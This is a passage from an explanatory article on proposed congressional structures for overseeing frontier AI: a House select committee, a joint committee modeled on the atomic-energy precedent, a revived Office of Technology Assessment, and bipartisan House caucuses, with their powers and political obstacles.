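Ted Lieu privately pitched Democratic leaders on a bipartisan House select committee, Solender reported. This would be the easiest of the new committees to create, because it needs only a simple majority of the House, and Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, will have one. House Democrats have given past select committees very different powers. Their 2019 committee on climate change could not issue subpoenas or advance bills, while their 2021 committee on the January 6 attack could issue subpoenas and often did. For an AI committee, subpoena power would matter most, because companies keep so much of the relevant evidence to themselves.

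Lieu tried something similar in 2024, when he and Obernolte led a bipartisan House task force on AI. It published a long report that December but could not advance legislation, and no frontier safety law followed.

#### A joint committee like the one for atomic energy

Slotkin modeled her proposal on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Newsweek quoted her as telling Time that the country had experience taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it".

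That committee was unusually powerful. It had nine members from each chamber and could send the same bill to both. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, had to keep the committee fully informed. A joint AI committee with those powers would remove one of the places where bills get stuck, because the House and Senate would start from the same text. Its bills would still face the 60-vote hurdle in the Senate and a possible veto.

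The comparison has an important weakness. In 1946, the government owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, so Congress could control the technology by overseeing one agency. Private companies own today's frontier models, and no agency has comparable authority over them. A joint committee would have little to oversee until Congress passed a law such as the SAFE AI Act.

Critics came to see the old committee as more a promoter of nuclear power than a check on it, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A small group of members who specialize in AI could similarly grow close to the companies they meet every week. Hawley, who suspects the companies of wanting to write their own rules, would have good reason to worry about that.

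Congress created the 1946 committee in a law that the president signed. It could create a new one by concurrent resolution, which needs only the approval of both chambers, so Trump could not veto it.

Van Hollen also proposed a bipartisan joint committee, which would hear from experts and develop bills. The existing committees would keep most oversight, so fewer of their chairs would object, but the joint committee would have less leverage.

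He also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Members now rely largely on companies, campaigners and a few outside researchers to explain what frontier models can do. An office with its own experts could have warned them, for example, that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon miss many of the best models. Because the office would advise members and have no power over companies, it is probably the least controversial of these ideas, though Republicans closed the original one to save money.

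#### The House caucus

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is only a group of members who share an interest, so it needs nobody's permission. It cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor, and leaders can ignore it. But it can help members of both parties agree on one text before they take it to a committee. In 2026, they largely failed to reach such an agreement.

It already has a rival of sorts in the Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, which Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding in September, Solender reported. That caucus also wants to work on a federal framework. Small companies might accept strict rules that apply only above a high compute threshold, but would have good reason to fight liability rules that apply to everyone.

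Moran may be the safety caucus's greatest asset. A bill can now pass the House without any Republican votes, but overriding a veto would take about thirty, and Republicans are more likely to listen to him than to Sanders.
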